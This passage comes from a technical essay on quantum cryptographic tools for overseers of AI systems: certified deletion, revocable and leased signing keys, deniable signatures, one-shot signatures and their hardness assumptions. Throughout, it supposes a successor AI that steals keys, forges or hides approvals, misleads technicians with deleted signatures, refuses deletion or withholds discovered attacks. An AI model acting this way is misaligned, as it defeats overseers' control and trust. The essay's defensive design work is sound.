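A subtler holder could measure every qubit in a basis halfway between the two. Each result then matches the encoded bit with probability $\cos^2(\pi/8)$, about 85%, whichever basis the overseers used, so this holder passes all 20 checks about 4% of the time. The scheme combines many mask bits to keep the holder's guess at the mask close to chance. If the mask is the sum of 20 bits, the guess is right with probability $\tfrac12(1 + 2^{-10})$, or about 50.05%.

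The overseers should accept only one attempt at a certificate, because a holder with a million attempts could guess all 20 check bits without touching the qubits.

They also have to keep the key secret until they have checked the certificate. A holder who knows the bases can measure the mask qubits in one basis and the check qubits in the other, which gives them both the message and a perfect certificate.

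Broadbent and Islam suggest encrypting a cheque in this way and sending the key on the day the cheque falls due, unless the recipient has proved by then that he deleted it. Overseers who sign approvals in advance could do the same. In January they might sign an approval to shut down a cluster and leave it, encrypted, with the site that would need it. If they change their minds in June, the site deletes the approval and sends a certificate proving the deletion. A successor that later takes over the site and also steals the key can't recover the site's copy of the approval.

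### Data that stays lost

Broadbent and Islam's scheme is secure even against a holder with unlimited computing power, but each key works for only one message, and the sender and recipient must share it. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extended the idea to public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt. In public-key encryption, the ciphertext determines the message, so someone with enough time could work it out. Under the paper's security definition, the attacker receives the secret key after deletion but still has limited computing power.

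Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, removed that limit for the time after deletion. To encrypt a bit $b$, their sender picks random bits $x$ and random bases $\theta$, and sends

$$|x\rangle_\theta, \qquad \text{Enc}\Big(\theta,\; b \oplus \bigoplus_{i:\,\theta_i = 0} x_i\Big).$$

The first part is the qubits, and the second is an ordinary encryption of the bases and the masked bit, where $\theta_i = 0$ means qubit $i$ is in the standard basis. As before, the holder deletes the message by measuring every qubit in the Hadamard basis.

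They prove that once the sender accepts a certificate, what the holder has left is almost the same for $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, so no amount of computing can tell the two apart. This property, called certified everlasting security, requires only that the holder could not break the ordinary encryption before sending the certificate.

Such a proof is hard because the ciphertext fully determines the message at first, but the message must be absent after deletion. Computational assumptions normally cover only what an attacker can do in limited time. Bartusek and Khurana solve this with a test that an efficient computer could run on the state after deletion. If the state passes, the mask is truly random to the holder. If real holders failed noticeably more often than holders given an encryption of zeros instead of the bases, an attacker could use the test to break the encryption.

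Even if the encryption scheme allows computation on encrypted data, the holder cannot keep an ordinary encryption of $b$ and still produce a valid deletion certificate. Using the qubits to compute such an encryption gives a superposition of many different encryptions of $b$. To keep one, the holder has to measure the superposition, and then it can no longer undo the computation, which it must do before deleting the original.

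After deletion, the older guarantee protects against an attacker who gets the secret keys, and the newer one protects against an attacker who gets unlimited computing power (*Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More*, 2026). For public-key encryption, Bartusek and Khurana show that the newer guarantee implies the older one, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could find a secret key without being given it.

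Everlasting security means the overseers only have to consider what the system holding the data can do on the day of deletion. A successor that breaks the encryption a year later gains nothing from what that system kept.

### A signing key that the holder can give up

A signing key is harder to delete than a message because the holder must be able to use it first. Morimae and colleagues built revocable signing keys by assuming only that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations, is hard for quantum computers.

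Leaving out the noise, their building block is a pair of functions with inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ that give the same output, $f_0(x_0) = f_1(x_1) = y$. The holder runs both functions on a superposition of inputs and measures the output. This leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0, x_0\rangle + |1, x_1\rangle\big).$$

If the holder measures this state in the standard basis, it gets one of the two inputs, which anyone can check by computing the function. If it measures in the Hadamard basis, it gets a bit $c$ and a string $d$ that satisfy

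$$c = d \cdot (x_0 \oplus x_1),$$

where the dot means counting shared 1s and keeping only whether the count is odd. Checking this equation requires both inputs, which the overseers can compute with a secret trapdoor. With one state, a holder could measure an input and guess $c$ correctly half the time. With many states in parallel, no efficient holder can pass both kinds of check if LWE is hard. The input can therefore serve as a signature and the pair $(c, d)$ as a deletion certificate.

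A key for signing one bit uses two groups of these states, one for 0 and one for 1. The signer signs by measuring the matching group in the standard basis, and later deletes the other group by measuring it in the Hadamard basis. Signing a 256-bit digest takes 512 groups. Lamport's signatures have the same layout, but here the signer can prove she erased the secrets she didn't reveal.

To sign several messages, the holder makes a chain of these keys, as with one-shot signatures. To revoke the chain, the holder deletes the unused groups of each earlier key and all of the last key.

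A certificate comes with a list $S$ of all the messages the holder has signed. An attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a public key, a certificate that the overseers accept for $S$, and a valid signature on a message outside $S$, even if it creates the key itself. So an AI system that signed five approvals openly and a sixth in secret would have to list all six or fail the check.

Keys and signatures grow with the number of messages, which hardly matters for twelve approvals. The trapdoor is a bigger problem because anyone who has it can find both inputs for any output $y$, and can therefore forge signatures as well as check certificates. The overseers have to keep it secret for as long as any verifier accepts the public key.

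### Lending a key from an ordinary computer

Key leasing aims at a reusable key that stays the same size. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (2024) builds on the qubits of Broadbent and Islam's scheme. The lender generates two ordinary keys, $k_0$ and $k_1$, for each qubit and attaches them:

$$|x\rangle|k_x\rangle \quad \text{or} \quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle|k_0\rangle \pm |1\rangle|k_1\rangle\big).$$

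The first form replaces a mask qubit and the second replaces a check qubit. If both are decryption keys that give the same plaintext, the borrower can use them in superposition without disturbing the state, so it can decrypt as often as it likes and still delete the key at the end.

That lender has to prepare qubits and send them. Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor*, let the lender work with an ordinary computer and ordinary messages:

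1. The lender secretly divides the positions into mask positions and check positions, and sends a function for each. Functions at check positions have two inputs for every output, and those at mask positions have one. The borrower can't tell them apart.
2. The borrower runs each function on a superposition, measures the output and reports it. At a check position it now holds two inputs, $a_0$ and $a_1$, in superposition. At a mask position it holds one.
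3. The two run a protocol that lets the lender apply a secret program to the borrower's inputs without seeing them. The program turns each input $a$ into a signing key $k(a)$ with $a$ hidden inside as a watermark.

Leaving out some working data, a check position ends up holding

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle|a_0\rangle|k(a_0)\rangle + |1\rangle|a_1\rangle|k(a_1)\rangle\big).$$

To delete the key, the borrower undoes the last step and measures the rest in the Hadamard basis. The lender verifies the results at the check positions.

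The watermarks are there for the proof. Removing a watermark would ruin the key, so anyone who can still sign must have the inputs at the mask positions. A borrower who had both those inputs and a valid certificate could solve LWE.

A signature that revealed whether $k(a_0)$ or $k(a_1)$ had made it would spoil the superposition, so Kitagawa and colleagues need an underlying signature scheme that avoids this. They obtain that scheme from LWE as well. Takeuchi and Xu reached a similar result at about the same time, but their proof needs an additional conjecture and their key generation takes many more rounds of messages.

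After the lender accepts the certificate, the borrower can't answer a new challenge as a key holder could, which is a different guarantee from that of Morimae and colleagues. It doesn't cover anything the borrower signed earlier, so the borrower could sign an approval in May, hide it, and honestly delete the key in June.

| | Revocable keys of Morimae and colleagues | Leased keys of Kitagawa and colleagues |
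|---|---|---|
| Approvals signed secretly before deletion | The holder has to list them | Not covered |
| Size of keys and signatures | Grows with each signature | Fixed |
| If the secret for checking certificates leaks after deletion | A thief can forge approvals | The borrower still can't sign |

Overseers who use leased keys can make hidden approvals useless by requiring each approval to answer a fresh challenge from the verifier.

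### Before the successor starts

Suppose the overseers are often away and lend the current AI system a revocable key for approving routine server restarts. The verifier accepts at most twelve approvals under this key, and only for restarts. By June the system has signed five, and the overseers want to start its successor on the same machines.

They first ask the current system for a certificate and the list of everything it has signed. They check the certificate on an offline computer that holds the trapdoor, and compare the list with the verifier's record. If the list contains a sixth approval that nobody has presented yet, they have the verifier mark it as spent. They start the successor only after these steps, so it inherits the machines without a working key. If it were already running, it could use the key before deleting it or refuse to delete it. If the certificate fails, they keep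 the successor switched off and remove the public key from every verifier.

The overseers could also remove the public key and skip the certificate. For one well-guarded verifier, that would be simpler and just as good. But Kitagawa and colleagues point out that announcing a change of keys takes time, which leaves a gap before everyone has heard of it. The overseers would also want a certificate in case a successor captures a verifier's backups. The successor could restore an old list on which the lent key is still valid, but this wouldn't bring back a key that the current system had really deleted.

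A failed certificate doesn't prove bad intent, because the quantum state may have decayed. Broadbent and Islam's scheme tolerates some wrong check bits, but the one by Morimae and colleagues requires every check to succeed, so the quantum computer would have to correct errors for as long as the loan lasts. Overseers who treat every failure as a theft will sometimes delay a harmless successor, but that is probably better than missing a theft.

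Deleting a signing key can't give everlasting security if anyone can check the signatures, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could still guess signatures until one passes the check. The same is true of a one-shot key that has already been used.

### Approvals that already exist

After the current system gives up its key, its five approvals remain valid. They are ordinary strings, and by June there may be copies in the verifier's log, the backups and an auditor's files. Measuring or erasing one copy doesn't affect the others, so nobody can recall a classical approval once it is public. The overseers can only change what verifiers accept, for example by setting expiry dates and checking the record of spent approvals.

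Morimae and colleagues also designed revocable signatures, in which the signature itself is a quantum state. The signer picks two random strings and a random sign, for example

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|011\rangle - |110\rangle\big),$$

and uses an ordinary key to sign the approval together with the hashes of both strings. A holder who measures the state in the standard basis gets 011 or 110, and the verifier checks that its hash is one of the two. To delete the approval, the holder measures in the Hadamard basis and gets 001, 011, 100 or 110. Each of these shares an odd number of 1s with $011 \oplus 110 = 101$, which is what the minus sign causes. With a plus sign, the number would be even. The signer knows both strings and the sign, so it can check the result.

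A random guess passes half the time, so a real signature contains many such states. The scheme requires only that one-way functions exist, a much weaker assumption than the hardness of LWE.

These approvals are revocable but not single-use. Once a holder has measured 011, it can no longer prove deletion, but it has an ordinary string that it can copy and present any number of times. The scheme therefore lets a holder either use an approval or prove that it never will. This would suit a site that keeps approvals for emergencies. If the overseers ask for them back before starting a successor, the site can show that it has no usable copy.

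### Deleting the evidence too

Çakan, Goyal and Raizes (2024), in *How to Delete Without a Trace*, point out that a deleted approval of this kind still leaves evidence. The holder keeps the two hashes and the ordinary signature on the approval. A verifier that follows the rules rejects the signature without a matching string, but anyone else can still use it to confirm that the overseers once signed. A successor might show the signature to a technician and say that the overseers had agreed to the action.

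Çakan and colleagues want deletion to leave the holder as if it had never received the signature. Their definition, certified deniability, requires that a simulator without the signature could produce everything the holder has left after deletion. It also requires that the number of deleted signatures stay hidden.

In their construction, the signer picks a secret subspace $A$, as for Ben-David and Sattath's tokens, and makes a superposition of its non-zero members, each with its own signature:

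$$\sum_{a \in A,\, a \neq 0} |a\rangle|\sigma_a\rangle.$$

Each $\sigma_a$ depends on a hash of $a$ and the message. The holder deletes the approval by sending back the whole state. The signer removes the signatures and tests whether the token $|A\rangle$ is intact. If it is, the holder can't have kept any $a$, because the signer could measure the token to get a member of the dual subspace, and nobody can obtain non-zero members of both subspaces. Without $a$, the holder can't show that a leftover $\sigma_a$ used the correct hash value, and anyone could have made one like it by choosing a convenient value.

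The proof treats the hash as an ideal random function. Çakan and colleagues also show why this idealisation would be hard to avoid. A holder might have a program that checks a signature and, if it is valid, signs a receipt with a key hidden inside the program. Checking a valid signature hardly disturbs it, so the holder could return the state and keep the receipt. No proof that treats the attacker as a black box can rule this out.

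Most overseers would probably want provable approvals rather than deniable ones, since an auditor needs evidence of what they approved. Overseers could keep their own log and use deniable approvals only for permissions they expect to withdraw.

### Copies outside the certificate

A deletion certificate covers only the state that the holder received, not copies that the issuer made. The sender of an encrypted message may still have the original. Whoever signs a revocable approval knows the strings 011 and 110, and either one completes a valid approval. A lender's computer can generate the ordinary keys it uses to build a leased key. If the successor captures these records, the borrower's honest deletion doesn't help.

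The overseers can't destroy all these records in January, as they would a root key, because they need some of them to check the certificate in June. They have to store the secret for the whole loan, preferably on a machine that the successor can't reach.

Certificates also provide no evidence about keys that nobody returns. If the overseers lent keys to seven systems and received six valid certificates, the seventh system may still be able to sign. The overseers need to record every loan from the start, in a list that the successor cannot edit.

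### Checking without a secret

Researchers have found ways to let anyone check a deletion certificate for an encrypted message, a problem Broadbent and Islam had left open. One method reverses the roles in the revocable signature. The secret bit is the sign between the two strings, 0 for plus and 1 for minus, and the hashes of 011 and 110 are public. Someone with the decryption key learns that the XOR of the strings is 101, measures in the Hadamard basis and works out the sign. To delete the bit, the holder measures in the standard basis, which destroys the sign and yields 011 or 110. Anyone can hash that string and compare the result with the public hashes. Several organisations could then confirm a deletion without sharing a secret that a later AI system might steal.

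Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* that every earlier scheme with everlasting security under standard assumptions needed a number of qubits per bit proportional to the security parameter $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 128$, a one-million-bit file would need 128 million qubits, ignoring constant factors.

The cause was a step in Bartusek and Khurana's proof that requires guessing the masked message. A guess at a $k$-bit message is right with probability $2^{-k}$, which makes the proof useless for long messages. Chung and colleagues guess one small piece at a time and show that the rest of the ciphertext doesn't reveal too much about that piece. For messages much longer than $\lambda$, they need only slightly more than one qubit per bit with Broadbent and Islam's kind of qubits. More advanced uses, such as leasing software, rely on coset states and take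 about four qubits per bit.

They also make these certificates publicly checkable with similar efficiency, if a lattice problem called short integer solution is hard to solve. Earlier methods either were less efficient or relied on obfuscation.

Approvals are short, so the saving would help the overseers little. It matters more for large files, such as a model's weights that a backup site must later delete. But a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each would still take at least 16 trillion qubits. The site would more likely store the weights under ordinary encryption and use certified deletion only for the short decryption key. The successor could then keep a copy of the encrypted weights, and their secrecy would again depend on how long that encryption remains unbroken.

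## The hardness assumptions and a more capable adversary

If anyone can check a signature, an attacker with almost unlimited computing power can forge one by trying strings in the public check until one passes. The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent this, because the attacker isn't copying anything. A less powerful attacker couldn't finish such a search, but could study the check, which is a published program, for a shortcut. Every publicly checkable scheme therefore relies on some computational problem that stays hard for the successor. Wiesner's banknotes avoid this requirement only because nobody but the bank can check them.

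The problem has to stay hard for as long as someone might accept a forgery. A forged approval is useless once every verifier has stopped accepting the key. If the twelve credentials expire in December, an attack discovered the following spring cannot be used to move any weights. By contrast, an eavesdropper can store encrypted data today and decrypt it in ten years, which is why everlasting security matters for deleted messages.

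Auditors may be able to rely on the log for longer than on the signatures. Suppose the overseers publish a hash of the finished log in January. A successor that broke the signature scheme in 2030 could still forge an approval with an old date, but if it added the approval to the log, the log would no longer match the published hash.

### From hash functions to obfuscation

Every ordinary signature scheme requires at least the assumption that one-way functions exist, because the step from private key to public key must be hard to reverse. Hash-based signatures require little beyond this assumption.

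Learning with errors (LWE) gives designers more to work with, such as the trapdoors in revocable signing keys, but it also gives attackers more structure to exploit. Suppose the secret is the pair $(3, 5)$, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. Someone publishes three equations, each with an error of at most 1:

$$4s_1 + 7s_2 \approx 2, \qquad 9s_1 + 2s_2 \approx 13, \qquad 11s_1 + 6s_2 \approx 17.$$

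The exact answers would be 1, 14 and 17. An attacker who treats the first two equations as exact gets $(2, 9)$, which is wrong. The third equation exposes the mistake, since $(2, 9)$ gives 7 instead of 17. Solving the equations has magnified the small errors. With a few more equations, the attacker could try all 529 pairs and keep the one that fits best, but real schemes have hundreds of unknowns. In general, the attacker sees a table of coefficients $A$ and the noisy answers

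$$b = As + e \bmod q,$$

and has to find $s$.

In plain LWE, every coefficient is random. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE save space by computing each block of coefficients from a single row. In one common pattern, the row after $(a, b, c, d)$ is $(-d, a, b, c)$, and the next is $(-c, -d, a, b)$. The length of the row is the degree $n$, and the rank $k$ is the number of these blocks the secret spans.

Cryptographers usually assume that no attack on LWE runs in polynomial time. Subexponential LWE is the stronger assumption that even attacks taking $2^{n^\delta}$ steps fail, for some constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Proofs about scrambled (obfuscated) programs often need this stronger assumption because they change a program one input at a time, and the tiny chances of detecting each change could add up over a huge number of inputs. One-shot signatures need it too. Huang and Vaikuntanathan explain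 that Shmueli and Zhandry's scheme combines obfuscation with three other tools, all of which can be built from subexponential LWE.

| Assumption | Mechanisms that need it |
|---|---|
| Secure hash functions | Lamport and Winternitz signatures, SLH-DSA, signing tokens that one trusted machine checks |
| LWE | Revocable signing keys, leased signing keys, one-shot signatures whose verifier holds a trapdoor |
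| Subexponential LWE | One-shot signatures that anyone can check |
| Post-quantum indistinguishability obfuscation | The same one-shot signatures, and signing tokens that anyone can check |
| Obfuscation of quantum programs | The streamlined one-shot signatures of Muraleedharan and colleagues, if they hide the first step of key generation |

The first three rows form a strict order, since each assumption implies the ones above it. Obfuscation comes lower in the table because people have less reason to trust it. It doesn't formally imply LWE, and the schemes that use it also need other assumptions.

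### What obfuscation hides

In the earlier four-qubit token, a valid signature on a 0 was any non-zero member of $A = \{0000, 1010, 0111, 1101\}$. One program could test membership by storing this list. Another could check that the first three bits of a string have an even sum, and that the second and fourth bits do as well. Both programs accept the same four strings. If someone pads them to the same size and scrambles one with an indistinguishability obfuscator, nobody can feasibly tell from the result which program was scrambled.

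This guarantee only covers programs that already behave alike, but proofs can use it to show that a secret stays hidden by swapping one program for another. Suppose a program reveals a password to anyone who enters an $x$ with $G(x) = y$, where $G$ stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random. If $y$ is a truly random 256-bit string, almost certainly no $x$ fits, so the program never reveals the password and its scrambled form looks the same as that of a program with no password in it. If $y$ is instead $G(x_0)$ for some secret $x_0$, nobody can feasibly distinguish it from a random string, so the password stays hidden from everyone who doesn't know $x_0$. The proofs for signing tokens use a similar swap when they replace the test for $A$ with a test for a larger subspace.

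An ideal obfuscator would go further and make the scrambled code no more useful than a sealed box that takes inputs and returns the program's outputs. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. In their counterexample, program $C$ outputs a secret string $b$ if its input is another secret string $a$, and otherwise outputs 0. Program $D$ takes a program as its input, runs it on $a$, and reveals a password if the result is $b$. Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs has almost no chance of guessing $a$, and so can't write a program that makes $D$ reveal the password. But anyone who has the code of $C$, however scrambled, can give it to $D$ and get the password. Combining $C$ and $D$ gives a single program that reveals its secret when run on its own code.

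The counterexample is artificial, and it doesn't rule out an ideal obfuscator for subspace tests alone.

Even indistinguishability obfuscation, the weaker kind, is hard to make secure against quantum computers. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai built it from well-studied assumptions, but a large quantum computer would break one of them, which concerns elliptic curves. Muraleedharan and colleagues describe two other lines of work. One builds mainly on LWE and has security proofs, but it is still far too inefficient for one-shot signatures. The other hides a program's logic among dummy operations and pairs of operations that cancel out. It has no security proofs, and researchers have already attacked it with machine learning, so overseers who expect a capable AI adversary should avoid this second approach.

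Muraleedharan and colleagues suggest hiding the first step of key generation in their streamlined scheme, but that step is a quantum operation. The obfuscator would have to scramble a quantum program, and cryptographers know even less about how to do that securely than they do for a classical program.

### What an oracle proof leaves out

Huang and Vaikuntanathan describe one-shot signatures as unconditionally secure in the oracle model, which replaces the programs $P$, $P^{-1}$ and $D$ with sealed boxes that an attacker can query but not inspect. The proof shows that the attacker needs an enormous number of queries to sign twice, however long it computes between them.

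Such a proof rules out every attack that treats the programs as sealed boxes. Anyone who breaks the real scheme must therefore learn something from the scrambled code. This is evidence that the design has no basic flaw, but it doesn't establish how much the code reveals. The hidden-subspace banknotes of Aaronson and Christiano also had an oracle proof, but the published polynomials meant to replace the oracle revealed the subspace.

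A successor would have the code and perhaps months to study it, so an oracle proof doesn't cover such an attacker.

### Trusting whoever runs the setup

Whoever generates the common reference string for one-shot signatures knows the short key from which every coset is generated, and can use it to forge signatures. The overseers can destroy the generator's copy of this key in a supervised ceremony, but another copy remains inside the published programs, hidden only by the obfuscation. A later AI system that finds no backup of the key can still try to extract it from those programs for as long as they are in use.

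A dishonest generator could also publish programs with a back door, such as one extra string that they accept. Users couldn't see it in the scrambled code. Witnesses could detect it by repeating the setup with the same random choices and comparing the results, but then they would know the key. To avoid that, they would have to inspect the software beforehand and trust the machine that runs it.

Several organisations could reduce this risk by each generating a separate reference string. The verifier would accept an approval only if it came with a one-shot signature under each string. To approve two actions with one credential, the successor would have to sign twice under every string, so one honest and careful organisation would be enough to prevent this. With three organisations, each approval would use three quantum keys.

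Hash functions avoid the problem because they have no secret setup. The fixed numbers in SHA-256, for example, come from the square and cube roots of small primes, so anyone can recompute them.

### The lattice results of November 2026

LWE belongs to a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time for degree $n$ and rank $k$ as

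$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $\text{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, which means slower than any polynomial but far faster than an exponential. Ignoring constants, doubling $n$ from 512 to 1,024 raises an exponential cost from $2^{512}$ to $2^{1024}$, but it raises $n^{\log_2 n}$ only from $2^{81}$ to $2^{100}$.

Before Anthropic released the paper, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that cryptographers could no longer consider the two structured problems hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson stressed that the computation required also grows exponentially in a polynomial of the rank. The practical effect might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this dependence on the rank.

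For now, the algorithm is useless against deployed systems. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the NIST standards for exchanging keys and for signatures. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. Both standards also keep the degree at 256 and add security by increasing the rank, which greatly increases the computation the new attack needs. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore recommends that organisations already using these standards do nothing immediately, since rushing to change keys could cause worse mistakes.

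CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and choosing the highest security level that each application can support. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It also said that re-evaluating earlier projections was urgent, because AI is providing ever more capable tools for analysis.

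Overseers who sign monthly certificates with ML-DSA don't need to switch schemes this year. But they could use a hash-based signature instead, which doesn't depend on lattice problems staying hard. A root key signs only a few certificates, so the longer signatures would add almost no overhead.

### Is plain LWE affected?

Revocable keys and one-shot signatures rest on plain LWE, which Anthropic's algorithm does not apply to. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Engineers who build these schemes should avoid using structured lattices to save space, because the algorithm exploits that structure.

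Other recent work does concern LWE more directly. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm* and similar titles can sound alarming, so it helps to compare the running times. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives classical algorithms that run in time $2^{O(n/\ln\ln n)}$, and *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) studies unstructured equations with small errors. Despite their names, algorithms this slow don't contradict subexponential LWE. The table shows why for $n = 2^{20}$, ignoring constant factors:

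| Running time | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| $2^n$ | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ |
| $2^{n/\ln\ln n}$ | about $2^{399{,}000}$ |
| $2^{\sqrt n}$, the limit if $\delta = 1/2$ | $2^{1{,}024}$ |
| $n^{\log_2 n}$ | $2^{400}$ |

With $\delta = 1/2$, the assumption is that no attack is as fast as the third row. An algorithm in the second row is much slower, so it does not refute the assumption. A quasi-polynomial attack, as in the last row, would refute the assumption for every $\delta$. Anthropic's algorithm therefore refutes the assumption for the structured problems it solves. If someone found a similar algorithm for plain LWE, the security proofs of one-shot signatures would no longer apply, even if nobody could run the algorithm on a real key.

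The most likely route to such an algorithm is the dihedral coset problem. It asks a quantum computer to find a hidden value $s$ from many states of the form

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0, x\rangle + |1, x + s\rangle\big),$$

each with a different random $x$. The states behind revocable signing keys have this shape, because their two inputs differ by an LWE secret. An efficient solution that also coped with imperfect states would therefore threaten LWE.

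*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a version in which $x$ and $s$ are lists of numbers and the modulus has only small prime factors. This doesn't automatically break LWE, because the noise in LWE makes some of the states faulty, and an algorithm that uses more states will get more faulty ones. Still, overseers who rely on plain LWE should watch this work more closely than the attack on structured lattices. *Beyond LWE* (2026) examines which post-quantum assumptions would remain if the dihedral coset problem could be solved efficiently.

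False alarms are also common. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for some forms of LWE, but other researchers found an error within about a week. In the summer of 2026, an argument about the dihedral coset problem cast doubt on the NIST standards. Keyfactor, a security company, reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved about two weeks later that the argument couldn't lead to an efficient solution.

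### New attacks as evidence

Recent attacks give reason to expect more broken assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an AI model developed and verified the HAWK attack in about 60 hours. The attack cut the estimated work to recover a key from the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ steps, a factor of about 67 million. For the next size up, the estimate fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$, which is still impractical.

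In December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

An attacker may not need to break an assumption. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) let AI agents search for flaws in published constructions and then checked the results themselves. Eight constructions failed, each time because the designers had misused an assumption. One hash for signatures gave two readable messages the same digest, so a signature on either would be valid for both. A recurring cause was joining inputs of different lengths without marking where each ended. Labelled fields prevent this mistake in an approval gateway. With twelve approvals a year, overseers can use a design simple enough to check for such errors.

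A theoretical breakthrough does not always weaken real systems. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that neither version of the model's algorithm outperforms exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

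Failed attacks can also raise confidence in a hardness assumption. CIRG notes that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. It treats these results, and the failure to find better attacks, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence if it was thorough, so the group asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent.

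The evidence of hardness is stronger for LWE than for obfuscation. People have been trying to break LWE since 2005, and there is now a reason to think it is safer than its structured variants. Post-quantum obfuscation is newer and has no practical version for attackers to test. For both, the evidence comes from today's AI models and from companies that publish what they find. A later AI system may be more capable, and it would have good reason to keep an attack secret until it needed to use it.

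### Hash functions as a second lock

Hash-based signatures are the safest choice against an unexpected mathematical discovery, but they don't stop someone who holds the key from signing twice. Tokens and one-shot keys prevent this, but they rely on much less certain assumptions. The overseers could require both kinds of credential on every approval. CIRG encourages such hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations.

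If the obfuscation failed, the successor would still need the hash-based key, and the overseers would be as well protected as with classical credentials. The second signature adds almost no new risk, because the other schemes already need a secure hash function to hash the approval.

CIRG also recommends designing systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly. For approvals, this conflicts with the limit of twelve, because the successor could also use a quick method of installing verification keys to install its own. The overseers could change schemes each January, when they have to install new keys anyway. They could respond to a mid-year attack by having the verifier reject all remaining approvals, but then they could not approve anything until they met in person to install the replacement.

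## How close the quantum schemes are to being built

Even if every hardness assumption holds, overseers who want one-shot signatures need a quantum computer that can create a signing key without errors and keep it intact until they use it. In June 2026, Muraleedharan and colleagues published the first circuit design detailed enough to count the qubits and gates (elementary operations on a few qubits) that this would take. They reported those counts but did not run the design on a quantum computer.

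The paper's design comes entirely from employees of BTQ Technologies, a cryptography company, and QPerfect, a quantum software start-up. Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication, called the design a breakthrough in an article that also points readers to an acquisition announcement by BTQ. Both companies benefit if one-shot signatures look close to practical use, though the paper openly describes what is missing.

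### The size of the circuit

Muraleedharan and colleagues count logical qubits, each of which stores its information across several physical qubits. A single physical qubit, such as a trapped atom, has errors too often for a long computation. The machine therefore regularly checks whether the expected relationships between the physical qubits still hold, which reveals errors without revealing the stored information.

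For one-bit messages, the counts depend on the security parameter $\lambda$ as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Bits in the public key | Logical qubits | Gates to create a key | Gates to sign, if the first measurement gives the wrong bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 206 | 226,000 | 311,000 |
| 6 | 60 | 745 | 18.8 million | 24.2 million |
| 10 | 180 | 2,438 | 678 million | 761 million |

At $\lambda = 10$, the workspace for computing a public key's hidden coset takes up 2,048 of the qubits. The computation takes one step for each of the key's 180 bits, and each step uses a block cipher to turn one 256-bit secret into the next. A quantum circuit has to undo its intermediate results, because any that remained would spoil the superposition. Keeping all 180 secrets until the end would take about 46,000 qubits. The design keeps at most eight secrets at a time and recomputes the others when it needs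 them, so it runs the cipher step thousands of times instead of 180.

An approval with a 256-bit digest would take 2,950 logical qubits and slightly more gates. After creating the key, the device must store 466 of those qubits until the overseers sign.

### Why small parameters give little security

With $\lambda = 2$ there are only 16 possible public keys. Anyone who creates 17 signing keys will have two with the same public key, and can use them to sign two different messages. A forger without a quantum computer can guess a signature, since 64 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings are valid under any given key.

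With $\lambda = 10$, guessing a signature takes about $2^{180}$ attempts on an ordinary computer, or $2^{90}$ steps with Grover's quantum search. These figures cover only the attacks that Muraleedharan and colleagues considered. To save qubits, they set one parameter to $2\lambda$, although Shmueli and Zhandry's proof requires at least $16\lambda$. They also say that $\lambda$ roughly describes an efficient attacker's chance of finding a collision. If that chance is $2^{-\lambda}$, then with $\lambda = 10$ the attacker has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one.

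The 256-bit secret is also long enough only if $\delta$ is close to 1, which is optimistic. Here $\delta$ is the exponent in the assumption that attacks take at least $2^{n^\delta}$ steps. With $\delta = 1/2$, the formula for the secret's length gives about 43,000 bits, and the whole design would need about 345,000 logical qubits. Even with $\delta$ close to 1, the formulas give more than half a million logical qubits for $\lambda = 128$. The much lower estimates for other one-shot schemes ignore constant factors.

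### What the counts leave out

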